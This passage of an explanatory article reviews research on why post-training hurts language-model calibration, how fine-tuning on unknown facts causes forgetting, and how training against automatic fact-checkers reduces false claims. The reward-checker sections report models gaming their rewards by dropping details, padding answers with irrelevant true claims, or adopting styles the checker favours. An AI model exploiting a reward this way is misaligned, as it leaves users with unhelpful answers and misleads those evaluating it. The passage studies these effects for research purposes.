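Researchers have since repeated OpenAI's comparison on open-weight models, for which developers often release the base version too. Most of them found the same damage. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU, and *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) covers seven pairs on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. Some of their results are below, with expected calibration error in percentage points:

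| Model and test | Accuracy, base → post-trained | Calibration error, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU | 74% → 79% | 6 → 11 |
| Qwen3 30B, MMLU | 81% → 83% | 4 → 14 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU | 73% → 74% | 10 → 25 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 49% → 48% | 4 → 48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Pro | 44% → 43% | 6 → 45 |

How much post-training worsens calibration depends on the model and the test. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the post-trained models without the chat format, to see whether the format caused the error. Post-training alone added about 13 points to the calibration error on average, and the chat format added about 3 more.

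Multiple-choice questions are a special case because one letter is the whole answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues measured confidence in free-form answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris" and "It's Paris"), and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 evaluations on trivia and math questions, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including the small ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Writing out a chain of thought also worsened calibration on math problems, even in base models, which became underconfident.

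Nakkiran and colleagues also separated two stages that OpenAI's comparison had combined. They tested three versions of one model from the French company Mistral: the base model, a version after SFT, and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Their theory allows a model to stay calibrated through SFT because SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. The evidence is limited because all three versions come from one base model, but the result agrees with the Qwen experiment in *Know When You're Wrong*.

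However, two studies found that post-training can improve calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration error than their base models on all three confidence measures, and were better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. This contradicts Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results for the same family, most likely because the questions or prompts differed, though neither study establishes this. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on trivia questions. Reasoning models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning were better calibrated than their counterparts, while those trained with only one of the two were worse calibrated.

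On balance, the evidence still suggests that post-training usually harms calibration, and that preference training is the most likely cause. It does not support the claim that this harm is unavoidable.

### Recovering the lost confidence

A miscalibrated model may still be more confident, on average, when it is right than when it is wrong. If so, its confidence scores are still useful, and someone can rescale them to match how often the model is right.

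The simplest way to try to improve calibration is to ask the model how sure it is. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that the confidence post-trained models state in words or numbers is better calibrated than the probabilities they assign. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who cite that result, found that post-trained models in their tests remained worse calibrated than base models whether they gave a percentage, chose a phrase such as "somewhat high", or judged an answer true or false. The test was demanding because the models had to rate all four options separately, including the three wrong ones. Presenting the answer as the user's helped more, cutting the calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average.

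Another approach adjusts the probabilities afterwards. Dividing the model's scores for the options by a number above 1, called the temperature, flattens the probabilities without changing their order. At a temperature of 2, options at 92% and 8% move to about 77% and 23%. Choosing the temperature normally requires questions with known answers, but *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) proposes using the better-calibrated base model to guide the choice instead.

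A more flexible method measures how often the model was right at each level of confidence on a set of questions with known answers, then replaces the model's confidence with that rate. In *BAS* (2026), this reduced calibration error on SimpleQA from typically 60–90% to low single digits. But SimpleQA's questions are so hard that a correction can achieve a low error just by assigning low confidence to nearly every answer. The paper's score for how useful the confidence is in making decisions rose from strongly negative to only about zero.

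*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) gives better evidence that the signal survives. GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, gave its answer a probability of 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did so on 45.7%. After correction, GPT-4o's calibration error on the test was 4.8%. Across the models and tests in the paper, rejecting answers with corrected confidence below 90% reduced the error rate on the rest to roughly 10% or less.

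## Experiments on fine-tuning with facts the model does not know

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it attributed some of the model's false answers to supervised training, because the people who write example answers cannot tell what the model has already learned. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who helped develop ChatGPT, expanded on this explanation in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. Later experiments confirmed that fine-tuning on new facts causes errors, though many of these errors may not arise the way he proposed.

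### Schulman's argument

According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, Schulman said in the lecture that a pretrained model contains a kind of knowledge graph, a network of facts from its training text. Fine-tuning then teaches the model how to use that graph to produce answers. An example that asks for the genre of Star Wars does this, since nearly every model has learned the answer, "Sci-Fi", in pretraining. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer is "Solo". If the film came out after the developers collected the pretraining text, the model does not know the answer. It may instead learn to produce a plausible title whenever a question asks for one, even for films it has never come across.

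The opposite mistake occurs if the pretraining text named the film's director, Ron Howard, but a labeler who doesn't know the name writes "I don't know", which teaches the model to withhold the name. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated Schulman's argument and expected both mistakes when developers fine-tune an open model on ChatGPT's answers, because the two models would have learned different facts.

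Schulman thought that models could already estimate, at least for simple questions, whether they had the answer. He proposed that supervised examples could teach them how to express uncertainty, and that reinforcement learning could teach them when to answer and when to express uncertainty, because it scores answers that the model itself produces. A model that invents film titles will occasionally be right by luck, but most of the titles will score badly. Goldberg suggested a high score for a right answer, a fairly low one for an abstention and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer.

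This requires a scorer that can recognize wrong answers. Schulman acknowledged that RLHF at the time rewarded whatever sounded right to people, and that a reward model trained on rankings gives little information about how much better one answer is than another.

Commenters on Goldberg's post raised two objections. One was that InstructGPT's SFT model made things up less often than the model with RLHF. But those figures come from tasks with a supplied text, and Goldberg's argument covers only questions that a model must answer from its weights. The other objection, which is harder to dismiss, was that if fine-tuning updates all the weights, the Han Solo example may teach the model the title, as pretraining would have done.

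### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google base model, on short questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset based on entries in the Wikidata database. They used twelve kinds of question, such as where a person was born or which label represents a musician, for both training and testing, and kept seven other kinds, such as who founded a company, for a separate test.

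To find out which facts the model already had, they put each question to it with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For every prompt they recorded the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

| Category | Rule | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The top answer is right with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
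| MaybeKnown | The top answer is right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The top answer is never right, but a sampled one is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The "Unknown" label seems accurate. In one comparison, models fine-tuned on other questions answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. The grading was slightly harsh because it required an exact match. When Gekhman and colleagues examined 100 answers that failed to match, 10 were paraphrases of the expected answer or differed from it only in how specific they were.

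They then built training sets of 6,142 questions each, varied the share of Unknown questions from 0% to 100%, and trained for up to 50 passes over the data. No person, place or answer appeared in both the training and test sets, so fine-tuning could not supply the test answers. A fall in test accuracy therefore meant the model had become worse at producing facts it had learned in pretraining. In this experiment, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning.

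### Slow learning, then lost facts

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model could reproduce most of the known training answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it could reproduce all of them, and its test accuracy had usually fallen:

| Training set | Accuracy with early stopping | Accuracy after 50 passes |
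|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Half known, half Unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |

These percentages are shares of all test questions, about a third of which were Unknown, so even a model that kept every fact would score only about 67%. The damage is clearest on the facts the model had known best. The model trained only on Unknown facts answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly with early stopping, but 55.8% after 50 passes.

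A training set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, which could itself lower accuracy. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from each mixed set and trained on the rest. With early stopping, which ended training before the models had learned most of the Unknown examples, the deletion made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the models trained on the full sets did worse than those trained on the reduced sets, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples.

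A linear formula describes the pattern fairly well:

test accuracy in % ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as fractions of the whole training set. If the model learns unknown examples that make up another 10% of the set, predicted accuracy falls by about 0.8 points. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across training sets and passes.

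The effect also appeared on the seven kinds of question left out of training, although it was less than half as large. For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without a basis, as Schulman had predicted.

Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MaybeKnown examples gave better results than fine-tuning on HighlyKnown ones. Accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions was 69.9% instead of 60.1%, with almost no loss of accuracy on HighlyKnown questions. Training on half-learned facts seems to help a model recall other half-learned facts. A study they cite, by Ghosal and colleagues (2024), points toward fine-tuning only on facts the model has mastered, since models fine-tuned on well-known facts were more factual than models fine-tuned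 on unpopular ones.

### Changing the answers to "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also took the half-known, half-Unknown set and replaced every Unknown answer with "I don't know". They reported accuracy only for the questions that the model then answered, which rose from 43.0% to 61.8% with early stopping. Converting their figures into shares of all test questions shows what the model gave up:

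| Training answers for Unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, early stopping | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Correct answer, 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know", early stopping | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

With early stopping, wrong answers fell by more than half, and right answers fell by about 7 per 100 questions. The model seems to have withheld some facts it had, even though the researchers had attached "I don't know" only to facts it lacked. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test Schulman's claim about withholding.

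Kang and colleagues (2024) found, more generally, that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. The model can be expected to invent names and dates if those responses contain specific names and dates, and to say it doesn't know if they are admissions of ignorance. This is close to Schulman's hypothesis, and it suggests that developers could reduce guessing by changing only the answers to unfamiliar examples.

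### Guessing or forgetting?

Schulman was concerned with models guessing when they lack a fact. Gekhman and colleagues measured a different problem, a fall in accuracy on questions that the model had been able to answer. They did not try to separate facts that the model had forgotten from facts that it still held but no longer produced.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat these errors as forgetting. They repeated the experiment on two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They trained each model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. The smallest model's accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the Unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, its accuracy stayed near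 96%. The two larger models' accuracy fell to about 85%. Accuracy fell more on facts that were less securely known. On MaybeKnown facts, the smallest model's accuracy dropped from about 64% to 43%.

The paper considers three explanations. Fine-tuning may teach the model a habit of answering when it doesn't know the answer, in which case any unknown fact should do similar damage. The model may be running out of storage, in which case the damage should depend on how many facts it learns. Or there may be interference, in which a new fact disturbs stored facts about things with similar internal representations.

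To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The smallest Qwen model learned both kinds completely. Training on a million facts about place-like names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million facts about identifiers lowered it by only about 4. Replacing the countries with invented labels barely changed either result.

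The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a place-like name with pieces of identifiers. They measured how closely the base model's representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities, then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Kind of name | Average similarity to real cities (maximum 1) | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
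| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Place-like name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simplified model of memory explains why similarity would matter. It represents each place x by a vector kₓ and each country y by a vector u_y, and a matrix W connects them. The model's score for the answer "x is in y" is u_yᵀWkₓ, and it gives the country with the highest score. One training step on a new place n with answer a changes W, which also changes the scores for an old place x:

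change in the score of y for x = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨kₙ, kₓ⟩

Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the country vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities for n. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures similarity for vectors of length 1. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its score for Greece as Milan's country also rises, in proportion to the similarity between the two cities' vectors.

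Suppose the model scores Italy 2 points above Greece for Milan, and each new fact about a Greek place raises Greece by 1 point relative to Italy for that place. If the new places have a similarity of 0.7 to Milan, each fact shifts the scores for Milan by 0.7 points, so three facts are enough to make the model answer "Greece". With a similarity of 0.1, it would take more than 20.

In practice the new facts name many countries, so their effects partly cancel. The typical disturbance then grows with the square root of the number of facts times their average squared similarity, so four times as many facts roughly double it. A stored answer with a small lead should be lost first, which fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown facts. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much. Even the identifiers, which had a small effect, had a similarity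 of 0.45 to real cities.

The experiment is good evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting, but it does little to test Schulman's claim about guessing. The test questions covered facts the model had already learned, and the training included no examples of abstaining, so the results cannot show whether the model became more likely to guess. Even if the model learned to answer questions about strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee", it might not do the same for real cities, because the questions look so different.

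### Learning new facts without losing old ones

The remedy that Kaplan and colleagues propose is self-distillation. They first train the model for one pass on known facts, which teaches it the question format, and save a frozen copy as the "teacher". They then train on the mixed set while penalizing the model for moving away from the teacher's predictions:

loss = loss on the training answers + λ · KL(teacher, current model)

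The KL term is computed for each token and works much like the penalty in RLHF that keeps a model close to its starting point. A new fact can still become probable, but the term penalizes shifts in the model's other predictions. In the main experiments, λ was 1.

The smallest Qwen model gave these results, measured as the share of answers that were right at the end of training:

| Training method | New facts | Known facts not used in training |
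|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, which trains small added matrices | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Updating only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Standard fine-tuning on known facts only | none included | 95.8% |

Self-distillation lowered accuracy on new facts by about one point and prevented most of the forgetting of old ones. Penalizing changes to the weights prevented much less, leaving final accuracy on old facts between 80% and 83%. Self-distillation seems to work because it preserves the probabilities of plausible rival answers. In a test with 10,000 invented places, accuracy on old facts fell by about 3 points when the penalty covered only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens. It fell by about 10 points when the penalty covered 76 random tokens, the same as with standard fine-tuning.

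Updating only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. This would suit a developer who wants to change how a model answers without adding to its knowledge. However, the paper's results tables conflict with a statement in an appendix that updating all the attention layers is not enough to prevent forgetting.

### From short questions to assistant data

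Training data for assistants also includes requests to write, summarize and explain, with any new facts scattered through the answers. Kaplan and colleagues tried their methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with answers generated by another language model. They tested the smallest Qwen model on 229 facts it had known before training. They also gave it 200 instructions and had a larger model compare its answers with reference answers.

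At the end of training, the model got 79.5% of the facts right with standard fine-tuning, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. At the fourth of five passes, the judge preferred the model's answers to the reference answers 50.5% of the time with standard fine-tuning, 52.3% with self-distillation and 47.2% with attention-only training. The difference between standard fine-tuning and self-distillation is within the usual variation between runs, so self-distillation did not noticeably reduce answer quality.

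The evidence of forgetting is weaker here than in the controlled experiment. The 7.4-point loss reported for standard fine-tuning is the drop from a peak of 86.9% after the third pass. Accuracy before fine-tuning was 82.1%, so the net loss was 2.6 points, or about six questions out of 229. That peak was also the highest score in any of the three runs, so stopping standard fine-tuning after the third pass would have protected these facts at least as well as self-distillation did.

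Gekhman and colleagues note that early stopping is harder to rely on when the data covers many tasks, because each task may have a different best stopping point. They did not test their findings on long answers or add examples from other tasks to the training data. Sorting facts by whether the model knows them is more difficult in a long answer, where one paragraph may contain several known facts and one new one. Gekhman and colleagues cite the FLAME study, in which fine-tuning on answers written using retrieved documents made a model less factual, probably because the documents introduced new facts.

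New facts in the fine-tuning data cannot explain every hallucination. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked recent models from four developers to choose between two similar scientists after reading a description that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. The models made many of these errors even though they answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly, so missing or forgotten knowledge does not explain those errors.

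Developers have still found the experiments useful. Meta, for example, aligned Llama 3's fine-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pretraining.

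## Training against automatic fact-checkers

OpenAI said ChatGPT gave false answers partly because reinforcement learning had no source of truth. In 2023, researchers began filling this gap with software that splits an answer into claims and checks each one. Training against these checkers has reduced false claims in open-weight models, but it has also produced models that score well by giving short, vague or irrelevant answers.

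### Ranking answers by their share of true claims

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-1 and Llama-2 to generate ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six short answers to each of 900 questions about medical conditions. They scored each response with an automatic version of FActScore, which measures the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

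Two answers to the same prompt formed a training pair if their scores differed, with the higher-scoring answer as the better one. Ten biographies of one person make up to 45 pairs, so 296 people yield up to 13,320 pairs without human judgment.

Tian and colleagues also tried a version that needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1 answered it 20 times. They grouped answers with the same meaning and used the largest group's share of the 20 as the claim's score. This relies on base models' tendency to be well calibrated, so a widespread misconception can still score highly. The method also doesn't check whether the claim matches the largest group. If a biography called Ma a flutist and the model answered "cello" 18 times out of 20, the false claim would score 0.9.

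### The DPO loss on one pair

Suppose one sampled biography says that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris, was born in 1955, plays the cello and studied at the Sorbonne. The last claim is false, so the biography scores 0.75. Another says that he was born in Paris, was born in 1951, plays the flute and studied at Harvard. It has two false claims and scores 0.5. The first biography becomes the better answer y₊ and the second the worse answer y₋, and DPO minimizes

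loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β · log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the better biography and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss to 0.63. To lower it to 0.29, the odds between the two biographies must change by a factor of about 59,000. That is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For two 100-token biographies, a change of between 5% and 6% per token is enough.

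The loss does not factor in which claims were false. In this pair, training makes the Sorbonne more likely and Harvard less likely. The method works only because, over thousands of pairs, true claims appear more often in the better answers.

### Fewer errors in biographies and medical answers

Tian and colleagues tested the models on 59 other people and 50 other medical conditions. The Llama-2 results are below, with the average number of right and wrong claims per answer:

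| Model | Biographies, right / wrong | Share wrong | Medical, right / wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat (Meta's RLHF model) | 19.0 / 6.4 | 25% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 36% |
| SFT only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 30% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 37% |
| DPO with Wikipedia scores | 17.1 / 2.0 | 11% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 22% |
| DPO with confidence scores | 11.3 / 2.1 | 15% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 30% |

Models trained using DPO with Wikipedia scores had error rates 58% lower than Llama-2-Chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. However, the researchers had trained their models on these kinds of questions, whereas Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant. When they applied the same training to Llama-2-Chat itself, its error rate fell by about a third on biographies and an eighth on medical questions. These smaller reductions are probably a better estimate of how much the method improves a finished assistant.

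The automatic checker that scored the training answers also scored the results, so the models could have learned to exploit its mistakes. To test this, Tian and colleagues paid people to check answers from Llama-1 against Wikipedia. These human checks confirmed that accuracy had improved. It rose by 26 points on biographies, close to the automatic checker's 25, and by 18 points on medical questions, where the automatic checker's figure of 27 was too high.

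The trained models also wrote in a plainer, less conversational style. Some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

### FLAME and the cost to helpfulness

Training a model to prefer answers more accurate than it can write itself can make it less accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) let Llama-2 7B look up documents while writing biographies, which raised its FActScore from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the model to prefer these biographies to the ones it wrote without documents, and its score without documents fell to 23.5%. When they instead trained it on rankings of its own biographies, the score rose to 41.6%.

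DPO probably taught the model to write with the same specificity without giving it the details, as SFT on unfamiliar facts can. Wrong facts per biography rose from 22.0 in the original model to 34.9, while right ones fell only from 14.4 to 12.7. This looks more like the guessing that Schulman described than the forgetting that later experiments measured.

Lin, Gao and colleagues then studied general assistant training with Llama-2 70B. The usual training, SFT on 3,200 human-written answers followed by DPO for helpfulness, led to longer answers with more errors. Their method, FLAME, changes both steps for prompts that call for facts. In SFT, it replaces the human answers with ones written by the pretrained model, to avoid introducing facts unfamiliar to the model. In DPO, it adds pairs made from the most and least factual of several sampled answers, and drops a pair if the two answers differ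 too much in helpfulness.

Compared with the ordinary recipe, FLAME raised FActScore on biographies from 42.3% to 47.9%. Wrong facts fell from 35.0 to 28.5 per biography, and correct ones rose from 24.6 to 25.9. A language model comparing the two assistants' answers to general instructions preferred FLAME's 51.2% of the time, so helpfulness did not suffer. When the researchers trained the ordinary SFT model on only the factual pairs, the judge preferred the resulting model's answers only 40.8% of the time.

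When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the ordinary model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a fairly short one. FLAME was still less accurate than the pretrained model, which scored 53.1% when given five example biographies. The pretrained model also wrote far fewer facts, about 29 per biography compared with FLAME's 54.

### Correcting mislabelled preferences

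Developers already have large collections of preference pairs, and in some of them the better-rated answer is false. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, proposed a way to reuse such data, called F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then minimizes

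loss = −log σ( β · (m − λ · Δh) )

Here m is the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO loss, and Δh is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise. When Δh is 0, this is ordinary DPO.

The researchers set λ to 100, which makes F-DPO's pressure to separate factually different answers last much longer than in ordinary DPO. In ordinary DPO, the pressure to separate two answers fades as m grows. With β at 0.1, it falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 when m reaches 20, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. With λ at 100, it starts close to 1 and stays there until m approaches 100.

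On Qwen3-8B, the hallucination rate fell from 0.424 to 0.302 with ordinary DPO and to 0.084 with F-DPO. Most of the extra gain came from the margin, since the rate was 0.150 with the margin alone and 0.280 with swapping alone. Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models tested, which supports the suspicion that ordinary preference data can reward false answers. F-DPO lowered the rate in six of the seven, but raised it from 0.098 to 0.116 in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

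This rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10. An answer with one small error can pass, so the figures are not comparable with FActScore. GPT-4o-mini had also labelled the training data, which makes the fivefold reduction less convincing. However, its scores correlated well with human scores on a sample (r = 0.8). TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions provide some independent evidence. On these, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

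### Checking answers during training

As a model changes during DPO, it may make new errors that the fixed set of answer pairs doesn't contain. Online reinforcement learning avoids this because the checker scores the model's new answers throughout training. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

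Speed was an obstacle. VeriScore, a checker that looks up claims with Google Search, took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds by checking many claims in parallel. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, and gave each well-formed answer the reward

F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · [1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0]

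where T is the number of claims and F the number that the search results support. The first term measures precision, the middle one detail and the last one relevance and general quality.

The need for the last two terms follows from the first. Adding a claim that has probability p of being supported raises the expected precision term only if

p > F / (T + 1)

A new claim raises the score only if its chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current score. If 8 of 9 claims are supported, the score is 0.8, and a relevant claim with a 75% chance of being supported lowers it. The model can therefore gain by leaving out details it is moderately sure of and by adding safe claims that nobody asked for. In an early experiment, when a model was asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that few details were available, and then listed correct facts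 about immigration law.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested several versions of the reward. The results below are averages over six tests of long answers:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate against original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
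| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The researchers report that rewarding only factuality made answers much shorter in some experiments, but in this comparison it led to more supported claims. The "+ 1" in the precision term may have discouraged very short answers, because a single true claim earns only 0.5. The judge preferred the factuality-only answers less often because they were less relevant. Adding the detail term without the relevance term lowered the win rate further, to 36.9%, as the model included more general statements that were correct but less pertinent.

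The main model's training reward counted precision and relevance but not detail. Training raised precision by 23 points and made the model slightly more helpful than the original. DPO on the same kind of data reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The improved model was still unreliable on hard subjects, and search results supported only 47% of the claims in its biographies. A version of VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final scores, and no human checked the results.

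*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) protects quality in a similar way. It scores facts with a checklist prepared in advance and adds a preference reward model for readability and a penalty for excessive length.

### All-or-nothing credit

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* that partial credit is the problem. Their method, Binary RAR ("retrieval-augmented reward"), scores an answer 1 if the checker finds nothing in it that contradicts a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. The checker, a larger Qwen model, reads the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims.

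This reward gives the model no reason to pad answers with irrelevant facts, because an extra true claim can't raise a score of 1 and an extra false one can reduce it to 0. But it also strengthens the incentive to write less. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 10 claims gets the reward 60% of the time and an answer with 20 claims only 36% of the time. Chen, Asai and colleagues relied on the penalty for drifting from the starting model to keep answers informative. In one test with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0.001, the model wrote very short answers of little use, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

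The researchers trained two Qwen3 reasoning models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average share of incorrect claims across two tests of long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% when VeriScore was the reward and 53.4% with DPO. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the claims the model stopped making were wrong.

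Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested short answers, with a prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" when unsure. PopQA asks about people, places and other entities, many of them obscure, and GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions. Wrong answers fell by 44.4 and 21.7 percentage points. (The paper's abstract writes "44.4% and 21.7% fewer", but the relative reductions are larger, at about 62% and 43%.) The paper's figures imply this breakdown of all questions:

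| Test | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Abstained, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20% → 18% | 71% → 27% | 8% → 55% |
| GPQA | 49% → 44% | 50% → 28% | 1% → 28% |

After training, the model gave a few fewer right answers and many fewer wrong ones. When the researchers required it to answer every question, it was as accurate as before, so it had not lost the knowledge.

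"I don't know" doesn't contradict any document, so it gets the same reward as a right answer. An answer with probability p of being right has an average reward of p, while abstaining always gets 1, so the reward alone would favour abstaining whenever the model isn't certain. The drift penalty again prevents this, because the starting model usually answers.

### Are graded rewards worse?

Chen, Asai and colleagues' best evidence against graded rewards is from AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges answers to general instructions. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 54.7 before training, 53.9 after training with Binary RAR and 42.2 after training with VeriScore. Training with a version of their own checker that rated factuality from 0 to 10 also gave worse results, because the model learned to write in styles that the checker rated highly.

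But the VeriScore comparison appears to use the factual score alone. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found the same drop in quality with that reward, and they eliminated the drop by adding the relevance term. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so Binary RAR's scores are stable partly because of when they stopped.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of reward more directly. Rewarding the share of supported claims gave marginally better accuracy per claim than all-or-nothing credit, but helped less when they counted only fully correct answers. All-or-nothing credit seems a simple way to prevent padding, but the evidence doesn't show that graded rewards with a relevance term are worse.

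### What the checkers miss

Binary RAR's checker looks only for contradictions. If a model makes up where a little-known chemist studied and none of the retrieved pages mention the chemist's education, the answer can still earn full reward. The researchers also dropped training prompts for which they found fewer than three documents. This makes the checks more reliable, but it probably removes many of the obscure subjects that models make up the most about.

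A checker that requires support makes the opposite mistake of marking a true claim as wrong if the search doesn't find evidence for it, so training may favour facts that are easy to find online. When Chen, Asai and colleagues changed VeriScore to penalize only contradicted claims, the model again padded its answers with less relevant facts.

Deciding which sentences need checking is also hard. When Lin, Gao and colleagues tried to exclude sentences such as "Of course" from FLAME's factual score, FActScore on biographies fell from 45.0% to 42.9%, probably because the model that picked out the factual sentences made too many mistakes.

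Using several checkers may reduce the influence of any one checker's errors. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) combines checkers for summaries, where the source document is available, and trains on the resulting preference pairs with DPO. But if the checkers all miss the same kind of error, combining them won't catch it.

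### Detail against accuracy

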